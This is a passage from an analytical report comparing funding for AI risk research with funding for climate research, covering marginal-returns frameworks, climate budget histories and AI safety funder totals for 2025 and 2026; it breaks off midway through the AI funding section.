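# Is AI risk research under-resourced compared with climate change and other large international problems?

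## The claim, and what has to be counted to test it

AI risk research is work to find out how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, how likely that harm is and how to prevent it. It includes laboratory study of AI models, forecasting, and research on the laws and institutions that might restrain their developers. Many people in the field say it has far too little money and far too few researchers. They often support this by comparing it with climate change, which scientists have studied for decades and for which governments created a standing body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to review the research.

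The best-known scholarly statement of the claim is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short consensus paper by 25 researchers that circulated as a preprint in 2023 before *Science* published it. They wrote that humanity was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. They estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications deal with safety, and called on companies and public funders to spend a much larger share of their budgets on it. Their only remark about climate change is that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront it, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They did not compare funding for the two problems.

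Popular versions of the claim compare resources directly. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions with a few underfunded national institutes and a community of researchers who would fit in one conference hall. (He discloses that he invests in AI companies.) Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, which she calls far fewer than work on climate change and far fewer than the scale of the coming changes warrants.

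### Three claims in one

Qureshi's sentence holds two separate claims, and a third often travels with them.

The absolute claim is that the AI risk research effort is too small for the risk, regardless of spending on other problems. Testing it requires an estimate of the risk and some idea of how far research would lower it.

The relative claim is that AI risk gets fewer resources than other problems of similar size. Testing it requires counting the resources for AI risk and for the other problems in the same way, and having a reason to think the problems are similar in size.

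The marginal claim is that the next dollar or researcher would achieve more in AI risk research than on other problems. This claim matters most to someone deciding where to put their money or career. It depends on how results grow with spending, which budget figures don't measure. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes a claim of this sort when it describes the work as "tractable and neglected".

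The three can differ, as climate change shows. An article in Nature, written a decade after the Copenhagen summit of 2009, put climate-related finance at more than half a trillion dollars a year. It also cited the IPCC's estimate that holding warming below 1.5 °C would take $2.4 trillion a year in the energy system alone until 2035. So funding for climate change, the usual comparison, was itself well below what climate experts thought necessary, at least for action. AI risk research could therefore have too little money even if it matched climate funding, or enough with far less if the risk turned out to be smaller or cheaper to study.

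The figure of 1 to 3% does not fit any of the three claims neatly, because it compares safety research with the rest of AI research, not with another global problem. Safety research could be adequately resourced even at a low share, and its share falls whenever other AI research grows faster, even if safety research is growing too. The figure does support the absolute claim if, as Bengio and colleagues accept, more capable systems create larger risks and the safety problems will probably not resolve themselves as capabilities improve.

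### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for the marginal claim is a formula that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, first developed in an informal version. The quantified form appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

- Scale: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
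- Tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability"): percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar, so the formula is true by definition. Neglectedness on its own measures only how small a field is, since a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one. Whether smallness makes the dollar more useful depends on whether a given percentage increase buys about as much in a large field as in a small one.

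An extra dollar achieves more in a smaller field if returns are logarithmic. In that case, a field's results B grow with its resources R as B = k × ln R, where k is a constant for the field, and each extra dollar adds about k/R. Adding $10 million to a $500 million field produces a gain of k × ln(510/500), or 0.0198k. Adding the same sum to a $5 billion field produces a gain of k × ln(5,010/5,000), or 0.0020k. If k is the same for both fields, the gain is about ten times as large in the smaller one.

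That factor of ten assumes that k is the same in both fields, meaning that doubling either one would do equal good. If doubling climate research did ten times as much good as doubling AI risk research, the advantage would disappear. How much k can vary is disputed. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for that range in fields with logarithmic returns, and adds that one problem can easily be 300 times larger in scale than another. *Against neglectedness* argues that the definitions in the 80,000 Hours formula give neglectedness too much weight.

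Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, derived the logarithm from a simple model of a research field. The field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each level. The hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, and researchers take the easy ones first. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. The first batch costs $10 million, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion, but each has roughly the same benefit. Every tenfold rise in spending therefore pays for about one more batch.

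Drug research offers some evidence for the pattern. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise linearly over time. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States did roughly that while spending on drug research grew exponentially. He grants that other causes may have contributed, and treats his "law" as a first approximation.

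It fails in several situations, and a young field is one of them:

- Near the beginning of a field returns may be better than logarithmic, and near the end worse. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. On a square-root curve, a field ten times larger has a marginal value about 3.2 times lower, not ten times.
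- Funders do not always assume a logarithm either. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy used a flatter curve in 2021 for the grants of the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve a tenfold difference in size lowers marginal value by a factor of only 2.4.
- The derivation excludes fields in which one discovery dwarfs all the others. If the safety of advanced AI hung on a single breakthrough, spending might show almost no return until the breakthrough came.
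- Some problems attract little money for good reasons. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of global ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but 80,000 Hours notes that many scientists think it very hard to solve. There, neglect is partly a verdict on tractability.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, R is everything invested in the field so far, whereas 80,000 Hours' scoring table uses annual spending. Two fields with equal budgets today can have very different totals. A field whose budget has always grown by 3% a year has spent about 34 times its present annual budget, while one whose budget has always grown by 50% a year has spent only three times its present budget. The old, slow-growing field will therefore have solved far more of its easy problems, and comparing annual budgets will understate how neglected the young, fast-growing one is.

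Future funding matters too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, early work on a risk is worth more, because nobody knows when the risk will arrive and because more people will probably join later, when returns have already diminished. This gives some theoretical support to the remark about lost decades. It also means that a donor who expects much more money to go into AI safety soon should count that money as well as today's budget.

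### The 10,000-to-1 comparison

Comparisons of this kind easily go wrong. For example, one answer on an online forum compares Open Philanthropy's grants for "potential risks from advanced AI", which it puts at $140 million over all years, with roughly $500 billion a year of climate-related financing, and concludes that climate gets around 10,000 times more.

The division gives about 3,600, not 10,000. Even 3,600 is not a like-for-like ratio, because it compares a total for all years with the amount for a single year. To reach 10,000, Open Philanthropy would have had to give $50 million a year, spending the whole $140 million in just under three years. Spread over five years, the grants come to $28 million a year, which raises the ratio to almost 18,000.

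The other fault works in the opposite direction and matters far more. The $500 billion appears to come from the Nature article, which reports an estimate of $510 billion to $530 billion for 2017 by the Climate Policy Initiative, a think tank. Much of that was private investment in projects such as solar plants, which are built to sell electricity, not to do climate research. The comparison therefore sets construction spending against research grants.

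It also compares one funder's spending with the whole world's. According to the forum answer itself, most of that funder's $140 million went to CSET, a think tank more concerned with arms races and international power struggles, or to OpenAI, which then had only a small safety team. The figure therefore understates funding for the whole field and overstates funding for technical safety work.

People also disagree about what counts as climate finance. The UN climate convention's total for 2016 was $681 billion, higher than the Climate Policy Initiative's partly because it included spending on energy efficiency. An official report estimated that rich countries had raised $62 billion for poorer ones in 2014, but India's government replied that only $2.2 billion should count.

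### What counts as research

The boundary is at least as loose for AI. A narrow count might include only staff with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles. A participant in an online debate proposed a far broader one, in which all of Alphabet's operating expenses, $203 billion in 2022, could count as AI safety spending because the company doesn't want to end the world and its programmers try to make software do what they intend. 80,000 Hours sensibly counts direct effort, by people consciously working on the problem, and treats useful by-products of other work as a reason to expect less from each extra dollar of direct effort.

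It also warns that a narrow problem tends to look more neglected than a broad one, so comparing technical AI safety with all of climate policy partly decides the result in advance. The comparison must also define each problem the same way when measuring its size and its budget. If the danger from AI includes terrorism and mass surveillance, the count should include research on those uses of AI.

*Technical AI safety research* is the part of AI risk research that studies and changes AI systems themselves. *Capabilities spending* is money spent on making AI systems more powerful and on the computers that run them. *Climate research* is work to observe, explain and predict climate change, its effects and the ways to limit it. *Climate finance* is investment in cutting emissions or adapting to warming. *Mitigation* is action that lowers a risk, not research that measures or explains it.

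| Activity | Does it count as research on the risk? |
|---|---|
| Safety teams inside AI companies | Yes, for the part of their work that investigates large-scale harm; the employer makes no difference |
| Product safety, such as keeping a chatbot from insulting customers | No, unless the work also bears on large-scale harm |
| AI ethics, such as research on bias or privacy | Only where it studies harm on the scale of a whole society |
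| Policy work | Research and analysis, yes; lobbying and campaigning, no |
| Climate observation, modelling, and studies of impacts and policies | Yes |
| Research and development in energy technology | On a separate line |
| Wind farms, sea walls and other construction | No; this is climate finance |

Two of these decisions about what to count are open to challenge. Bengio and colleagues list reducing bias among the research problems that safety budgets should cover, so a count based on their list would include more AI ethics research than this one does.

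Energy technology is harder to classify, and the decision affects far more money. One reason to leave it out is that developing a better battery doesn't show how fast the planet is warming. But technical AI safety research includes inventing remedies as well as studying dangers, and better batteries are remedies too. Counting safety techniques but not energy technology would make climate research look smaller than it is by the standard applied to AI. Yet if energy technology were added to the climate total without comment, it would dwarf climate science itself. This report therefore lists energy technology on a separate line, so that readers can compare the two efforts with and without remedies.

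## What climate research has cost and what it has found out

There is no official total for world spending on climate research. The two best substitutes are databases of research grants and the budget of the United States government. The databases cover many countries but leave out most of what governments spend directly on laboratories and satellites. The US budget includes a good part of that direct spending, but only for one country.

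### Research grants around the world

*The misallocation of climate research funding* (Overland and Sovacool, 2020) gives the widest count of grants. It draws on a database of 4.3 million awards for research of every kind, worth $1.3 trillion, from 333 funders in 37 countries. The database doesn't mark which grants are for climate research, so Overland and Sovacool searched the titles and summaries for climate terms, once with a short list and once with a long one. The short list has nine terms, such as "climate change", "greenhouse gas" and "climate policy". The long list has 89 and includes engineering terms such as "photovoltaic", "heat pump" and "electric vehicle".

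Averaged across the two searches, funding for climate research from 1990 to 2018 totaled about $40 billion in the natural and technical sciences and $4.6 billion in the social sciences and humanities, or about $1.5 billion a year overall. Climate research accounted for 2.38% of all research funding in the database in the search using the short list and 4.59% in the search using the long one.

Part of the difference between the two lists is energy technology, which should be counted separately. Applying each list's share to $1.3 trillion gives about $31 billion, or $1.1 billion a year, for the short list and about $60 billion, or $2.1 billion a year, for the long list. The lower figure is closer to spending on research into the climate problem itself, though the short list would also pick up a grant for a better battery if its summary mentioned greenhouse gases.

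These totals cover only grants that researchers compete for. China, France and Germany pay for much of their research through general funding to universities and institutes, and it is hard to know which topics that money went to. A grant database also misses most of the cost of building a satellite. So $1.5 billion a year is a minimum, and actual spending is probably well above it.

Overland and Sovacool report that $393 million went to social science research on mitigation, but this doesn't match the percentages they give for it, 5.21% of climate research funding and 0.12% of all research funding. $393 million is only 0.9% of $44.6 billion. The two percentages do agree with each other, since 5.21% of the short list's 2.38% is 0.12%, and either one implies about $1.6 billion. Overland and Sovacool identified mitigation research by reading a random sample of 1,500 social science grants, and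 $393 million may be the value of the mitigation grants in that sample, before scaling up to the whole database. That is a guess, since the appendices do not explain the figure and the journal does not appear to have corrected it. The percentages are safer to use, and the abstract on the website of Overland's institute gives only the 0.12%.

The underlying records are poor as well. Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022), in *Science for whom*, tried to build a better dataset from the websites of 154 research councils. They started with 114,201 projects and discarded more than half because they were duplicates, had no budget or lacked basic information. When they wrote to the lead researchers of the remaining 45,200, the contact details for 45% of the projects did not work. One researcher who replied could not recall what the grant had paid for or whether anyone had spent it.

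The same paper attributes about $1.5 trillion of funding "for climate change and energy topics" to the councils, citing the 2020 study, but the $1.3 trillion in that study is for all research. Quoting the larger number as climate research spending overstates the grants by a factor of about 30.

### The United States budget

The US Global Change Research Program coordinates climate and environmental research across 15 federal agencies and adds up their reported spending. Its first budget, in the National Research Council's *Our Changing Planet* (1988), was $133.9 million for fiscal 1989. A year later the total was $664 million. Most of that rise came from a change of definition. Pennisi's *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* reported that NASA had moved almost $500 million into the programme. The next request, for $1.034 billion, did include new money.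 Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF* put the rise at $375 million and reported that most of the budget went to satellite design and data handling.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) puts selected years into 2023 prices, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NASA | National Science Foundation | Other agencies | Total |
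|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 763 | 86 | 179 | 1,028 |
| 2000 | 1,589 | 255 | 447 | 2,291 |
| 2010 | 1,350 | 384 | 934 | 2,668 |
| 2020 | 1,597 | 267 | 813 | 2,677 |
| 2021 | 1,727 | 709 | 1,217 | 3,653 |
| 2022 | 1,815 | 764 | 1,314 | 3,893 |
| 2023 | 1,774 | 836 | 1,637 | 4,247 |

The total roughly quadrupled in 33 years, but it was flat from 2010 to 2020 and then rose by more than a third in one year. In that year, the National Science Foundation's contribution rose from $267 million to $709 million, and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million. These jumps suggest that agencies changed what they counted, as NASA had in 1990, though the Congressional Research Service gives no reason for them.

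An older source, the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010), shows the opposite trend, with support falling from $2.2 billion in 1990 to $1.8 billion in 2008, both in 2008 dollars. Its 1990 figure is far too high to be consistent with the budgets of the time.

The U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Our Changing Planet* (2024) puts the programme's research budget at $4,221 million for fiscal 2023, with $5,140 million requested for the following year. These sums leave out the Energy Department's supercomputers and most of the satellites and ground stations that agencies first set up for weather forecasting and other daily operations, even though climate scientists depend on them. A single weather-satellite programme can cost more than several years of the research budget. GeoXO, the next American series, will cost about $13 billion over its lifetime,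 even after the government cut it from $19.6 billion, according to Business Today's *Trump satellite cuts could set US weather forecasting back nearly a decade* (2026).

The 2024 table does not list spending on observations from space separately, but older tables do. The Climate Change Science Program, as the US programme was called under George W. Bush, spent $1,691 million in fiscal 2006. Of this, $493 million, or 29%, went to NASA's observations from space, and $1,198 million to everything else, including fieldwork, modelling and studies of impacts. The satellite share for 2007 was estimated at 36%. So even without research satellites, the US government was spending more than $1 billion a year on climate research twenty years ago.

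Linear interpolation between the years in the table gives a total of about $65 billion for the American programme from 1990 to 2018, in 2023 prices. That is more than Overland and Sovacool found in grants from all 37 countries. The two totals can't be added together, because they use different price bases and they overlap, since American agencies also give grants. But a realistic figure for world spending on climate research must be several billion dollars a year, which is still tiny compared with climate finance.

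### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American series ends with fiscal 2023. *Why Trump axed the Global Change Research Program* (Waldman 2025) reported that the Trump administration removed the programme's federal staff from their positions in April 2025. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press accounts, says that the government also cancelled the contract supporting the coordinating office and dismissed the people writing the next national climate assessment. By 2 July the programme's website was offline. Nobody now publishes a total for federal climate research, so the effect of the cuts has to be worked out from the budgets of separate agencies.

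Proposed cuts have been much larger than enacted ones. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to reduce NASA's whole budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). Congress gave it $24.4 billion. For fiscal 2027 the White House has tried again. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, written for the American Geophysical Union, sets out the request and the reply of a House committee in May, in millions of dollars:

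| | Fiscal 2026, final | White House request, 2027 | House committee, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Earth science | 2,153 | 1,021 | 1,325 |
| NOAA research office | 634 | 0 | 620 |
| National Science Foundation, all fields | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |

The House committee would keep the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service and much of the country's ocean and climate monitoring, but would cut NASA's Earth science by 38.5%. A Senate draft released in November 2026 would keep funding for all three agencies flat or raise it slightly (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). It includes $6.2 billion for NOAA and $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The two chambers had not agreed by then, and the government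 was running on temporary funding until 11 December (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending*).

Money that Congress approves does not always reach researchers. NOAA had made 229 grants by 2 September 2026, compared with an average of 891 by that date, according to UA.News' *NOAA надало на 74% менше грантів у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the environmental news site Mongabay. Many NOAA grants pay for local adaptation projects, so only part of the drop is in research. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, which maintains one of the main American climate models, is "facing dismantlement", according to The Fulcrum's *Federal Cuts Leave Florida's Hurricane Forecasting and Recovery System Stretched Thin* (2026).

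Some of the proposed savings are very small. PreventionWeb carried a report on a NASA proposal to end the missions of two satellites that measure carbon dioxide, which would have saved $16 million out of a $6 billion cut. Both satellites were already in orbit and working, and if a series of measurements like theirs stops, later funding can't recover the missing years.

### How the field built its knowledge

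The best-known series of climate measurements began in March 1958, when Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, started measuring carbon dioxide continuously with one instrument on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Earlier readings were scattered and inconsistent, and many scientists expected the sea to absorb most of the carbon dioxide from factories and cars. Keeling measured about 315 parts per million. Within a few years he could show that the level swings with the seasons, as northern plants grow and decay, and that it was rising from year to year. It has since passed 420. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for some weeks in the spring of 1964, leaving a gap in the record.

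Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so measurements from one mountain can represent the planet. Temperature, rainfall, ice and ocean heat differ from place to place, so measuring them requires networks of instruments. When the American programme began, scientists had very few data sets that covered the globe or went back far enough to reveal a change, according to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017). Weather satellites were already in orbit, but their instruments generally lacked the accuracy and long-term stability to detect slow trends. NASA planned its Earth Observing System in the 1980s to provide that accuracy and stability, and Congress approved it in 1990. Its stated aim was to produce 30-year records of land cover, sea level, airborne particles, ocean colour and other variables.

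The World Ocean Circulation Experiment, an international survey with heavy American funding, produced the first systematic global data set on the ocean's physical properties. Earlier surveys were only regional. Drifting Argo floats now sample the ocean continuously. On land, the AmeriFlux network linked separate stations that measure how much carbon dioxide forests and fields take in and release.

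The National Academies also describe a dispute over whether satellite temperature readings contradicted those from thermometers on the ground. Early satellite analyses had found almost no warming. Other researchers could settle the question because they had the raw data, and they traced much of the discrepancy to slow changes in the satellites' orbits.

Climate models developed alongside the measurements. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how energy, air and water move between them. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a model of a single column of air to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2.3 °C of warming. By the late 1980s many groups had global models that gave different results, and it was hard to tell whether the cause was the physics or the set-up. So the groups agreed to run identical experiments. They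 began with atmosphere models around 1990, and in 1995 started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project for models that join atmosphere and ocean. Each group runs the same cases, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and publishes the output in a common format. Researchers outside the group can then look for the process that makes the results differ. The project costs much less than a satellite, and much of modern climate science depends on it.

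The best-known use of observations and models together is attribution, which means establishing what caused the warming. The German physicist Klaus Hasselmann laid out the statistical method from 1979 onwards. Each possible cause leaves a different pattern, or fingerprint. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at all heights, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Researchers use models to calculate the pattern for each cause, then test which combination best reproduces the measurements and whether natural variation could have produced the measured pattern by chance.

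The stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, although ozone loss accounts for part of the cooling. In 1995 the IPCC wrote cautiously of a "discernible human influence" on climate. In 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. It estimated that humans had caused about 1.07 °C of warming by the 2010s, practically all of the warming observed.

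### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

The attribution of warming to human activity went from tentative to nearly certain in about 25 years. Researchers made much slower progress on how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide eventually causes. The standard measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles.

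The arithmetic is short. Doubled carbon dioxide traps extra energy, about 3.9 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet warms until it loses that much more to space. If it loses λ extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming, then:

sensitivity = 3.9 ÷ λ

If nothing but temperature changed, λ would be about 3.2 and the planet would warm by 1.2 °C. But warming causes other changes, which physicists call feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and this takes about 1.3 off λ after allowing for a related change in how temperature falls with height. Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces, which takes off about 0.35. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that clouds take off another 0.42. That leaves λ at about 1.16, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C.

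The main uncertainty is the effect of clouds, which the IPCC put between –0.10 and 0.94. The low end gives a λ of 1.68 and a sensitivity of 2.3 °C, and the high end gives a λ of 0.64 and a sensitivity of 6.1 °C. An error of about half a watt therefore lowers the estimate by 1.1 °C in one direction or raises it by 2.7 °C in the other. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker pointed out in 2007 that this asymmetry makes very high values hard to rule out, even when researchers measure feedbacks more accurately.

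In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney led a small group of scientists who met for a few days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the National Academy of Sciences on carbon dioxide. They had results from two modelling teams. Manabe's models gave about 2 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and those of James Hansen, at NASA, gave about 4 °C. Manabe later recalled that Charney allowed half a degree of error on each side. The group reported a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value.

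The range then hardly changed until 2021. The IPCC repeated it in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013 because several new studies of the observed warming pointed to low values. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, again with 3 °C as the best estimate. This range is half as wide as Charney's, but the comparison is approximate, because "likely" in IPCC usage means at least two chances in three, whereas Charney's group attached no clear probability to its range.

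The range narrowed because the IPCC relied on other kinds of evidence, not because the models agreed better. In the model comparison that preceded the 2021 report, sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, a wider spread than in the previous round. For the first time, the IPCC did not base its range directly on the spread among models.

Some of this work concerned clouds. Satellites had by then measured for decades how much energy the Earth reflects and emits, and two that NASA launched in 2006 carried a radar and a laser that could measure the vertical structure of clouds. Researchers could check how low clouds over warm oceans respond as the water below warms, and compare this with very detailed simulations of small patches of sky. Both the observations and the simulations indicated that these clouds thin out and let in more sunlight. The IPCC estimated that this work halved the uncertainty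 about clouds between 2013 and 2021, and made a very low climate sensitivity hard to defend.

The warming since the nineteenth century gives an independent estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019 the surface warmed by about 1.03 °C. Human activity had by then added about 2.2 watts per square metre, of which 0.59 was still heating the planet, mostly the ocean. The 1.03 °C of warming had balanced the remaining 1.61 watts. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts, so the estimated warming is 3.93 × 1.03 ÷ 1.61, or 2.5 °C. The 2.2 figure is uncertain because particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight and offset part of the greenhouse effect, and nobody knows exactly how much. The IPCC's range for this figure was 1.5 to 2.9 watts, which by itself moves the estimate between 4.3 and 1.7 °C.

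During the 2010s researchers found that this method also tends to underestimate climate sensitivity. The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly so far, and cool water there helps maintain bright low clouds. As those regions catch up, the planet will probably become more sensitive than the historical record implies. This bias explained much of the conflict in the evidence that had led the IPCC to lower its range in 2013.

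Ancient climates provide evidence against high estimates of climate sensitivity. At the peak of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 5 to 7 °C colder than before industrialisation. Ice cores preserve air from the period, so scientists know how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere held, and geological evidence shows how far the ice sheets reached. If sensitivity were much above 4.5 °C, the ice age should have been colder than the evidence suggests.

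None of these lines of evidence narrows the range enough alone. Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined them in 2020, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Few values far from 3 °C are reasonably compatible with the clouds, the historical warming and the ancient climates all at once, and the calculation gave a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. It assumes that the three kinds of evidence have largely separate errors. The team spent much of the paper testing what happens if that assumption is wrong, in which case the range widens to 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

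This took four decades partly because the world had warmed by only about 0.3 °C by 1979, too little to separate from natural variation, and more money could not have changed that. Good global measurements of ocean heat had to wait for the Argo floats, which reached near-complete coverage only in the mid-2000s, and cloud radar was not launched until 2006. More money might well have brought both forward. The method of combining the evidence needed very little money, but there was less evidence to combine in 1990, and researchers had to find out why their methods disagreed before they could trust the combined result.

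Spending in any one year is therefore a poor guide to results. In fiscal 2006 the American programme spent about $165 million, or 14% of its non-satellite research budget, on studying climate feedbacks and reducing uncertainty in projections. Climate sensitivity was a named target. Seven years later the official range for climate sensitivity was as wide as in 1979. The studies that finally narrowed it used instruments and records from that period and long before.

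### The argument that the money went to the wrong questions

The best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3 °C in both 1979 and 2021, so a government that had accepted the first figure would have known roughly what it was facing. Overland and Sovacool similarly consider the basic physical science mature, and they see the urgent puzzle as how to get people to act on what they know. They think funders assumed that politicians and citizens would change their behaviour unprompted once natural scientists had worked out causes, effects and technical remedies. But from 2007 to 2017, coal output grew by 8%, oil by 13% and gas by 25%.

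The natural and technical sciences received about 770% more money for climate research than the social sciences. Much of the social science work dealt with adaptation, disasters or ancient civilisations, and only 0.12% of all research funding went to the social science of mitigation. Physical scientists study the Arctic because it warms fast and its melting ice raises the sea. A good deal of social research followed them there, although the region produces few emissions.

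Overland and Sovacool answer several defences of the imbalance. They respond to the argument that natural science needs costly equipment by noting that the average climate grant in their data was slightly larger in the social sciences, though the data do not include satellites. They answer the suggestion that social scientists have fewer useful ideas by citing carbon taxes and "climate clubs", groups of countries that cut emissions together, as ideas that need more study. They also think more physics will not persuade the remaining sceptics, because most of them are outside science.

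They are social scientists and disclose that interest. They also criticize their own field, citing one count in which 29% of 4,444 energy studies had no research design and another review that found 96 theories on the narrow topic of why people accept new technologies. It is not obvious that more money for work of that quality would have cut emissions.

Early federal budgets give the complaint some support. In fiscal 1989 the American programme had $22.0 million for human interactions, about two-thirds of it for policy studies. The 1990 request raised funding for the rest of the programme by half but left that sum unchanged. In fiscal 2006 the programme had $9.7 million for comparing the consequences of different policy responses, less than 1% of the research budget excluding satellites, though other social research appears under other headings.

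Sovacool himself, in the 2022 paper with Daniels and AbdulRafiu, concedes that such findings "do not stand unchallenged". A team led by Max Callaghan analysed more than 400,000 climate publications and found that, relative to the literature, recent IPCC reports over-represented the social sciences and under-represented engineering and agriculture. This weakens the idea that social research went unheard, but it does not contradict the grant figures, since a field can be short of money and still be well represented in the reports.

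A failure to act on climate change doesn't prove that there was too little research on how to act. Governments could have adopted high carbon taxes long before 2020, but most chose not to. Technical work did change behaviour in at least one case. Overland and Sovacool cite a fall of over 99% in the price of solar panels between 1975 and 2012, and people buy cheap panels whatever they think of climate policy. Research was only one of the causes of that fall. Overland and Sovacool accept that their data cannot explain why funders divided the money as they did, or exactly how they should have divided it. They do establish that funders spent very little on finding out how societies might cut emissions, so nobody knows what better-funded research would have found.

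## How much is spent on AI risk research, and how many people do it

No government or organisation appears to add up spending on AI risk research every year, as the United States government did for its own spending on climate research until fiscal 2023. The money comes from private donors, governments, AI companies and ordinary university budgets. Only the donors publish much about it, and they seldom separate research from campaigning and training. Most parts of this count therefore have a low figure, which includes only money or people clearly devoted to research, and a high figure, which includes all that might be.

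### Private donors

The fullest list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is an online platform through which people give money to AI safety projects, and it is one of the 13 funders on its own list. It warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. The edition of 1 November 2026 gives these sums, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
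|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; it has published no list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a web page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Its target; it had raised over 60 by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
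| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round of grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
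| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money its predecessor had left when it closed |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |
| **Total without Coefficient** | **157** | **852** | |

The $1 billion from Coefficient needs checking, because Coefficient has used that figure for several things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its giving to all causes passed $1 billion in 2025, after growing by more than half in a year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a separate $1 billion commitment from Coefficient to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Manifund also describes the 2026 money in one place as going to "catastrophic risks", which would include pandemics.

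Muehlhauser (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is Coefficient's main funder and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). The $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which Coefficient reports separately at more than $150 million so far in 2026. The AI figure is about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient was on track to give to all causes in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

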